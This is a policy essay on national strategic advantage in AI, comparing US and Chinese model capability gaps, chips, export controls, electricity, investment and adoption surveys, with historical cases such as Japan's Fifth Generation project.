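Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that intelligence agencies spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them anyway. The reply is convincing about what agencies will do, but it doesn't show that their actions will deter anyone. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), such threats assume that states can detect a dangerous level of progress, can interrupt it, and can prevent smarter-than-human AI by doing so. The last assumption is doubtful if most of the progress comes from software, because researchers can start again on other machines.

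Sabotage weakens the race argument in one respect, because it gives a state that falls behind an alternative to submission. It could also make a large lead dangerous. A government that announces it is racing for dominance gives its rivals a reason to attack its data centres.

### The state that uses AI most widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks for strategic advantage in what happens after a technology is invented. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over time and come to be used across most of the economy. Ding contrasts them with the "leading sectors" that many historians and politicians watch, which are new, fast-growing industries where one country can capture most of the early profits.

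A country can gain more output from a modest improvement across many industries than from rapid growth in a small one. If an industry that makes up 3% of the economy doubles its output, the economy grows by 3%. If a new technology raises output by 10% in industries that make up 60% of the economy, the economy grows by 6%, whether or not the country invented the technology.

Ding's mechanism can take decades, because firms first have to find uses for the technology, then retrain staff and reorganise their work around it. Ding argues that their speed depends on "skill infrastructure", the institutions that train large numbers of competent engineers and connect universities with industry. A country with a few brilliant laboratories but too few ordinary engineers will invent things that other countries put to better use. Decades of higher productivity then fund greater military and diplomatic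 power. Michael Horowitz makes a related argument that armed forces gain from an invention only if they can afford it and reorganise around it.

The first of Ding's three historical cases is Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines, so machinery spread through more of its industries. In the second case, the United States overtook Britain between about 1870 and 1914. Germany was ahead in the new chemical industry, but the United States was strong in machine tools and interchangeable parts, which many industries could use, and its colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. The third case is Japan's failure to overtake the United States.

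Three cases are a small sample, and each has other explanations. America, for example, also had a fast-growing population, a huge home market and plenty of land and coal. Knowing who won also makes it easier to say which technology was general-purpose and which skills it needed. Finally, the theory explains relative growth among large countries better than it explains power, since Singapore could use AI more widely than any other country and still not be a great power.

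Another objection is that AI may need fewer skilled people to install it and fit it to new work than the machines in Ding's cases did. AI agents can increasingly write the software that connects them to a company's systems, and could do the work of some of the engineers a country lacks. If so, AI may spread much faster than electricity did, and a broad base of engineers may matter less. But agents can't settle who is liable for a mistake or persuade a hospital to change how it works, so institutions would still slow adoption more in some countries than in others.

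Ding expected the United States to gain most from AI, because it was better placed than China to spread AI specialists throughout its economy. Other countries can gain too, since one country's use of AI doesn't prevent another's. A state slightly behind the leader loses little, provided it can still buy or download good models. By this reasoning, rules that delay a frontier model by some months do little strategic harm, but a country could lose a great deal if its rules discourage banks, factories and hospitals from using AI.

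### Chips, models and platforms that others depend on

A state may lose access to AI that it doesn't control. Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, and propose two measures: the share of the nation's AI compute that it controls, and the share of its frontier models that are developed domestically. A country that ran nine tenths of its AI on foreign-owned data centres would score 0.1 on the first measure, however much AI it used. Clancy and Naugle compare such a country to an air force that flies imported aircraft from borrowed airfields.

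A rival can attack the same dependence. Clancy and Naugle list accelerators (AI chips), electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as resources that a state can try to increase at home and cut off abroad. These take different lengths of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may lack the electricity to run them. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without estimated quantities, so it shows where a state could apply pressure but not how well that pressure would work.

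A supplier has power over its customers if there are few alternatives, if new ones take years to build, and if ending the trade would hurt the supplier less than the customer. TSMC easily meets the first two conditions, but it depends on American chip designs and customers, so a refusal to sell would badly hurt Taiwan as well. Using this power also tends to weaken it. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exporting photoresist and two other materials for making chips and displays to South Korea. Korean companies looked for other suppliers and began to make more at home, and their factories kept running. American controls on chips have likewise pushed China to build its own industry, though with much more difficulty.

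Platforms and standards can also provide strategic advantage. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running code on its chips, so switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting some of their code. A popular open-weight model can also become a standard, giving its makers influence over how others build their products. But it gives them little power to coerce users, who can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

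Under the chokepoint account, states that do not lead in AI models, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, have an advantage, as does China with its rare earths. Their advantage is mostly the power to withhold supplies, which can win concessions in a negotiation but falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Western governments have been in an AI race with an East Asian rival before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer for AI. It would run many processors in parallel and use logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them.

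Japan was already beating American companies in consumer electronics and memory chips, so the announcement caused alarm. The US government took it as a challenge to its technological dominance, much as it had taken Sputnik in 1957. From 1983 to 1993 the Department of Defense spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which covered chips, computer design and AI software. American firms pooled research in a consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Japan invited Britain to join its project, and a British delegation went to Tokyo in October 1981 to discuss it, but Britain set up its own programme. It was named after John Alvey, the chair of the committee that proposed it. The European Community started ESPRIT, a series of joint research programmes that lasted until 1998.

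None of these programmes produced the machine intelligence that had caused the alarm. The Japanese project built parallel computers and advanced the theory of parallel logic programming, but ordinary workstations were soon faster and cheaper, and its machines failed commercially. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The American military programme also missed its main goal, though later self-driving vehicles built on the ones it developed. MCC, which closed in 2000, started Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. Alvey and ESPRIT trained researchers and got companies and universities to work together, but did not revive the European computer industry.

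Neither Japan, which started the race, nor the countries that followed it won. The United States pulled ahead of Japan in the 1990s, but for reasons that had little to do with the Fifth Generation. Ding argues that Japan led in making electronics, while the United States was better at using computers. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, summarises his explanation that the United States had a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists, brought computers into all kinds of work, and raised productivity across the economy.

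Ding's explanation fits the timing, but Japan had other problems. Its property and share prices collapsed after 1989, its banks spent years dealing with bad loans, and its workforce began to shrink. It also had only about half as many people as the United States. These problems would have slowed Japan even if its offices had used computers widely, so the case supports Ding's theory but doesn't show how much of the difference diffusion explains.

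Japan also had a potential chokepoint in the late 1980s, when it made most of the world's memory chips. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could upset the military balance by selling chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Japan never did so. It relied on America for its defence and export markets, and within a few years South Korean companies were taking over the memory business. Intel and Microsoft, both American, controlled the standard design of the personal computer, and their control lasted longer than Japan's lead in memory.

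Japan's case is little evidence for or against the frontier account, because the AI of the 1980s couldn't do AI research. It does show how a country can fare after losing a technology race that couldn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Japan remained the world's second-largest economy until 2010, and its companies still sell materials and machines that every maker of advanced AI chips needs.

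## Who leads in models, chips, electricity and investment

Premise 4 of the race argument requires a rival close enough to overtake the leader. In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones have ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months, mostly because evaluators measure different things. The United States is much further ahead in chips and investment, while China has far more electricity.

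### From test scores to months

Evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs. A plain average of the scores can mislead, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have scores on all of them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, jointly estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. If two students each solve 60% of their questions, the one who took the harder exam gets the higher ability estimate.

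The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, scored the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. CAISI (2026) assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

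The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability needed to score 50%, and its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the capability value that best predicts each model's known scores. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI of 150. A model can match the leader in coding and still be well behind in mathematics, but a single number doesn't show such differences between subjects.

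Evaluators convert score differences into months by comparing release dates. The backward gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower gains 10, and the follower is 5 points behind, the backward gap is four months and the forward gap is six. Anyone considering a pause needs the forward gap, because it measures how long the leader could stop advancing before the follower caught up. But it requires a forecast, so nearly all published figures are backward gaps.

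### Kimi K3 as a worked example

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both gaps for Moonshot's Kimi K3 just after its launch on 16 July. K3's preliminary ECI of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the backward gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to all the leading models gave 6.1 months.

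K3's score was uncertain, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. According to Epoch AI's published scores for earlier models, American developers passed the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in late April 2026. K3 could therefore have been about three to seven months behind American models, even if everyone had agreed on the index.

scaling01 measured the forward gap as the time Chinese models would need to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it estimated at 161 on the ECI. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model on 7 April. On their current trend, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months later, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot would take 8.6 months on its own trend.

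Moonshot seems to have beaten that 11-month forecast. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, less than seven months after Mythos Preview. It scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a different scale for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that no public American model had reached that level before Claude Fable 5.1, released around 1 September. K3.1 Pro was therefore ahead of the older Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated almost level with Mythos Preview. The comparison mixes two indexes, so it is only a rough check, but a pause based on the forecast would have been too long.

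### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI, which has tracked the gap longest, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. After Kimi K3 appeared, some observers thought that China had almost caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months. The Chinese company Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.2, in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did not give its lag in months but rated it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

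| Source | Chinese model | Basis | Backward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks, some private | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Public and private benchmarks | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
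| thezvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Personal judgement | 6 months (median guess) |
| Flanders-China | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Expert opinion | "Couple of weeks" |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

The two rows from scaling01 cover the same model in the same week, so they differ only because they use different indexes. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of benchmarks. In July, 58% of its weight came from agent tasks and short coding problems, which were K3's strengths. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 points, third in the world and three points behind Claude Fable 5. The ECI includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 did much worse.

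Raschka's figure also depends on the day it is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because Moonshot had released nothing newer. A backward gap is longer when measured just before a Chinese release than just after it.

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which often makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported about 3% in October. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the leading American model 2.7% ahead in March and concluded that the gap had effectively closed.

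Such percentages depend heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% in CAISI's tests. Both scores were close to the maximum, so they could not differ by much. On PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model scored 44%.

The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Top models had about 1,500 points on Arena's scale, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is a fair measure of which model people like to use. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking. But most voters ask questions that several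 models can answer well, so Arena is a poor measure of which model can do the hardest research.

### Private tests and unreleased models

Developers can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and they choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI's evaluation, which included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen, put it level with models that were eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on public science and mathematics benchmarks but scored 42% on the private PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

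In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it used private tests or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version, with 55 points (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It scored 46 on the new one, and the gap between the top model and the best open-weight model grew from three points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Secrecy explains only part of the change, because the new index also tests different skills. It includes more scientific work, where K3.1 Pro is weak, scoring 34% on a benchmark of research tasks against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Chinese models can do well on private tests. K3 came second in July on one that covers long office tasks. K3.1 Pro also had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line.

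The American lead has grown since then. According to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the new index by early December, and K3.1 Pro was 12th with 47. The gap had widened from 12 points to 18 in less than six weeks, with no major change to the index.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, but the public had no model of similar strength until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Counting from February would add three and a half months to the American lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, perhaps by a month. Ordinary users get nothing from an unreleased model, but its maker can use it for research, so it matters most on the frontier account of strategic advantage.

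It is reasonable to worry that CAISI is biased, since it belongs to a government competing with China and outsiders can't check its private tests. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Opinions also don't divide by country. Fedasiuk, an American, thinks China has caught up. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be "actually widening", and 祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the new Artificial Analysis tests are reasonable because they measure long and difficult work.

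At the end of 2026, the best Chinese model is therefore probably three to eight months behind in general ability, and closer in some kinds of coding. It is further behind in other skills, including cyberattacks, where *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well short of the best models. As thezvi points out, a month's lag also matters more than it used to, because models now improve faster.

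China leads the United States in open-weight models. In December, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as China's K3.1 Pro. China also has more companies able to produce strong models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions against dozens of Chinese developers, so China depends less on the success of any one company.

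### Compute and Chinese chip output

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in test scores. The United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the biggest AI supercomputers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Developers use most of their compute for experiments, not for the final training run. A company with a tenth of the chips can therefore try fewer ideas, and it has less compute left to serve customers. It can make up ground by inventing more efficient methods, by copying published ones, or by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI doubts that the first two help companies with fewer chips much more than those with more, which also have excellent researchers and read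 the same papers. Distillation does favour the follower, and might reduce the compute it needs several-fold. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this narrows a tenfold disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

China's own factories cannot yet supply the missing chips. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 AI chips would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to about 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster and TSMC was making more of them. Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier but not the only one, so these figures somewhat understate Chinese output. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines limit the other suppliers too.

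Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. This uses more electricity, but China can get electricity more easily than advanced chips. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, had more total computing power than Nvidia's comparable system but needed about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation.

### Export controls and the remote-access rule

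The US export controls of October 2022 applied to chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the US government restricted those chips too, by basing the limits on total processing power and processing power per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

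These rules controlled where a chip went but not who used it. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could legally rent one in a data centre in Southeast Asia and use it over the internet. A rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whoever supplies the chips or runs the data centre must obtain the licence, because the US government has little power over the Chinese customer.

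Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If its new models were still as close to the frontier at release as before, the longer wait would increase Moonshot's maximum lag by about six months and its average lag by about three. Releases by other Chinese companies would fill part of the wait, unless those companies had also lost access. Ahmed (2026) similarly warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

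Changing compute needs are also making the controls more effective. To train an agent, a developer has it attempt similar tasks many times in simulated software environments and rewards the successful attempts. DeepSeek's efficiency gains mostly reduced the cost of earlier stages of training. 祁 expects agent training to use more and more compute, so that companies without enough chips will struggle even if their designs are very efficient.

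Such forecasts call for caution, because after four years of controls Chinese models are no further behind than Epoch AI's long-run average. One explanation is that Chinese companies got around the controls by renting or smuggling chips and by stockpiling them before each new rule. Another is that without controls China would have caught up by now. Nobody can observe that outcome, but Chinese developers complain more about chips than about money or talent, which favours the second explanation. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese factories may have improved.

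Export controls and American safety rules push the gap between American and Chinese models in opposite directions, so the seven-month average doesn't show the effect of caution alone. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the better question for anyone planning a slowdown is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, data and researchers, and how much from American models and hardware.

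### Electricity, money and researchers

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. By each government's count, China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity that year and the United States added about 49. The difference in usable power added is smaller than the capacity figures suggest, because most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which do not produce power all the time.

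American data centres nonetheless use more electricity than Chinese ones. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put the American share of the world's data-centre consumption at 45% in 2024 and China's at 25%. Data centres used more than 4% of all electricity in the United States that year, but only about 1% in China. American companies increasingly struggle to connect their chips to the grid, while Chinese companies have spare power but too few chips. Electricity could become a Chinese advantage if China's chip supply improves, or if connecting to the American grid takes longer than getting new chips.

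Private investment is the most lopsided measure. According to the Stanford index, investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one. This count leaves out much of what governments spend, including China's large state investment funds, and what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on their own data centres. With that spending included, the ratio is probably closer to the 12 to 25 implied by Graylin's rough totals. Moonshot's results suggest that each dollar buys more progress for a follower than for a leader, which must pay for the experiments that fail.

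American investment has not stopped the decline in researchers coming from abroad. According to the Stanford index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. Most Chinese researchers who have gone to American institutions have stayed, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does after adjusting for living costs. So the United States still has a very strong workforce but is adding to it more slowly. The effect on its models may take years to appear, and by then AI may be doing more of the research.

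### Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

No developer in Europe, or in East Asia outside China, is close to the frontier in general-purpose models. France's Mistral is Europe's best-known AI developer. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on the ECI in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had 146.8 and a week-old model from China's Alibaba had 139.4. In July 2026 six developers, four American and two Chinese, had models above 50 points on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Google DeepMind does some of its work in London, but Google controls the models.

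These countries also have little compute of their own. All countries other than the United States and China together account for about a tenth of the biggest AI supercomputers. South Korea is trying to get more, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply its government and largest companies with more than 260,000 advanced chips. Their AI companies also receive little private investment. In 2024, American companies received $109.1 billion, while British ones received $4.5 billion, South Korean ones about $1.3 billion and Japanese ones less than $1 billion, according to the previous year's Stanford index.

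Figures for private investment in AI companies miss most of what Taiwan and South Korea contribute, because they exclude spending on chip factories. Taiwan's TSMC alone planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, several times the private investment in all of China's AI companies the year before. South Korea leads the world in AI patents per person. Europe's strongest position comes from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC doesn't have these machines, so it has to use older equipment that takes more steps and produces more defective chips.

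Electricity is a weakness for Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Europe accounted for about 15% of the world's data-centre electricity consumption in 2024, but Draghi found that its companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The three Asian economies import most of their fuel, and Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Taiwan therefore has to find power for any large data centres it builds as well as for its chip factories, which are more valuable to it and harder for its partners to replace.

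## Who uses AI more

On Ding's diffusion account, advantage depends on how many people, offices and factories use AI. Many commentators think China is ahead on this measure. The evidence is contradictory, partly because people use "adoption" to mean four different things: having tried a chatbot, using one regularly, using AI in a firm's operations, and installing automated machines in factories.

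A country can lead on one measure and trail on another. In the second quarter of 2026, 24.7% of working-age people in Japan used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, compared with 33.0% in the United States, according to Microsoft figures in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). But in 2023 Japanese manufacturers had 419 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with 295 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association.

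### People who use chatbots

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares more countries than any other source. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, based on anonymised records from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. A single use counts, so the measure is stricter than having ever tried a chatbot but looser than regular use.

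| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| Taiwan | 26.4% | 31.8% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% |

By the second quarter South Korea had reached 40.6% and Singapore 64.3%. Neither the West nor East Asia consistently uses AI more. Singapore is far ahead of every Western state, while Japan is behind most of them. Shares vary more within the EU, from 17.5% in Romania to 48.4% in Ireland, than among China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States builds most of the leading models but ranks 21st in the world in AI use.

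Surveys give somewhat different numbers. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025. About 25% used it for private purposes and 15% for work.

Japan's low figure may partly reflect language. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 70% correctly in English but only 50% in Japanese. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese on a harder version, slightly better than in English. Microsoft thinks such improvements helped raise Japanese use by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. It also notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but models also became more useful in other ways over the same months, so it doesn't show how much language mattered compared with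 other causes, such as public attitudes.

Usage records from OpenAI and Anthropic leave out mainland China almost entirely, because neither company offers its services there. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's share of the world's working-age population would predict. The ratio was 3.7 for South Korea and 3.6 for the United States. Developers also have no usage records for open-weight models that run on other people's machines, so some use of Chinese AI goes uncounted in every country.

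### Counting users in China

Microsoft's figure for China is probably much too low. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the data cover parts of the country poorly. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government agency, surveys the public instead. Its *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) reports that 602 million people, 42.8% of the whole population, had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) gives a later CNNIC estimate of more than 700 million by mid-2026, over half the population.

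CNNIC's count of AI users in China is much higher than Microsoft's, even without the children and pensioners it includes. CNNIC's age breakdown implies about 412 million users aged 20 to 59 at the end of 2025, while Microsoft's estimate of 16.4% of people aged 15 to 64 comes to about 160 million.

Phone use is a likelier explanation. Microsoft's software runs mostly on PCs, and the company's adjustment for devices may not work well in China, where 99.6% of internet users go online by phone but only about a third use a desktop computer. Among Chinese users of generative AI, 86% use phone apps and 34% use websites. Microsoft also found almost no growth in China between late 2025 and early 2026, while CNNIC found a great deal.

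CNNIC's figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts anyone who used generative AI even once in six months. About 41% of the users it counted had used an assistant built into their phone or other mobile device, and some may have asked it very little. CNNIC is also a government agency, so it has some reason to report success.

The nearest American equivalent is the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 55% of people aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025. CNNIC's 412 million users are about half of all Chinese people aged 20 to 59. The two surveys thus put the countries close together, whereas Microsoft's data put the American rate at nearly twice the Chinese rate. China has far more users in total by either method.

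### What firms report

Surveys of firms are even more sensitive to method, as the American ones show. Between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, reports that about 18% of firms used AI but that those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may have used a chatbot that their employer had not bought or approved.

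Survey wording also affects the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The reported share of firms using AI rose from about 9% in June to about 18% at the end of the year. Under the old question, the share had been growing by 68% a year and would have reached only about 12% by then, so the new question may account for most of the increase.

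Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The American survey includes smaller firms, which use AI less, so the United States would probably be ahead if both surveys counted the same firms. Within the EU, the share ranged from 42% of firms in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. In Microsoft's data, Danes use AI about as much as Americans and much less than the French, so chatbot use is a poor guide to business use. Britain's Office for National Statistics put the share of British firms using AI at 23% in September 2025.

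Singapore's official figures show the same difference by firm size. In 2024, 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms used AI, compared with 62.5% of larger ones. *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds* (Jing, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that workers in Taiwan were adopting AI faster than their employers were planning for it.

Japan's communications ministry asks people in several countries the same questions. In its 2025 white paper, 26.7% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 59.2% in Germany, 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. About 55% of Japanese companies used it in their work, against 90% or more in the other three countries. Microsoft's data also put Japan behind most Western countries. But the ministry surveyed people online, which tends to miss those who use technology least, so its percentages don't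 represent whole populations. CNNIC's national figure for China was only 17.7% in December 2024 and 36.5% the following June.

### Why American and Chinese surveys disagree

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects three comparisons of AI use in China and the United States, with different results. In a July 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. In a March 2025 McKinsey survey, the figures were 56% for Greater China and 57% for North America. In Microsoft's data for the first half of 2025, 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States.

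SAS surveyed managers responsible for AI or data, who are more likely than most managers to work at organisations that use AI. It counted trials as use. A slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented the technology, so Chinese organisations may simply have started more trials. The survey also predates DeepSeek's R1 and most current AI agents.

The McKinsey figures seem to describe respondents' own habits, not those of their firms. In Greater China, 25% regularly used AI only for work and 31% used it both at work and at home, for a total of 56%. In North America, the shares were 15% and 42%. Greater China usually includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, so this isn't strictly a comparison of China with the United States. Microsoft's figures cover the whole working-age population, most of whom would never take part in a business survey, and they are also affected by the problem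 with phones.

Even if these surveys are all accurate about the people they cover, they don't show which country's firms get more out of AI. A better survey would randomly sample firms of every size in both countries, record what each uses AI for and how often, and weight the results by employment. CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion. It also points out that some American use depends on Chinese models, such as Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.

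### AI Plus and its targets

In August 2025 China's State Council set numerical targets for AI adoption in its "AI Plus" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications is supposed to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The document doesn't specify whether these are percentages of people, firms or devices, which gives officials wide latitude to say the targets have been met.

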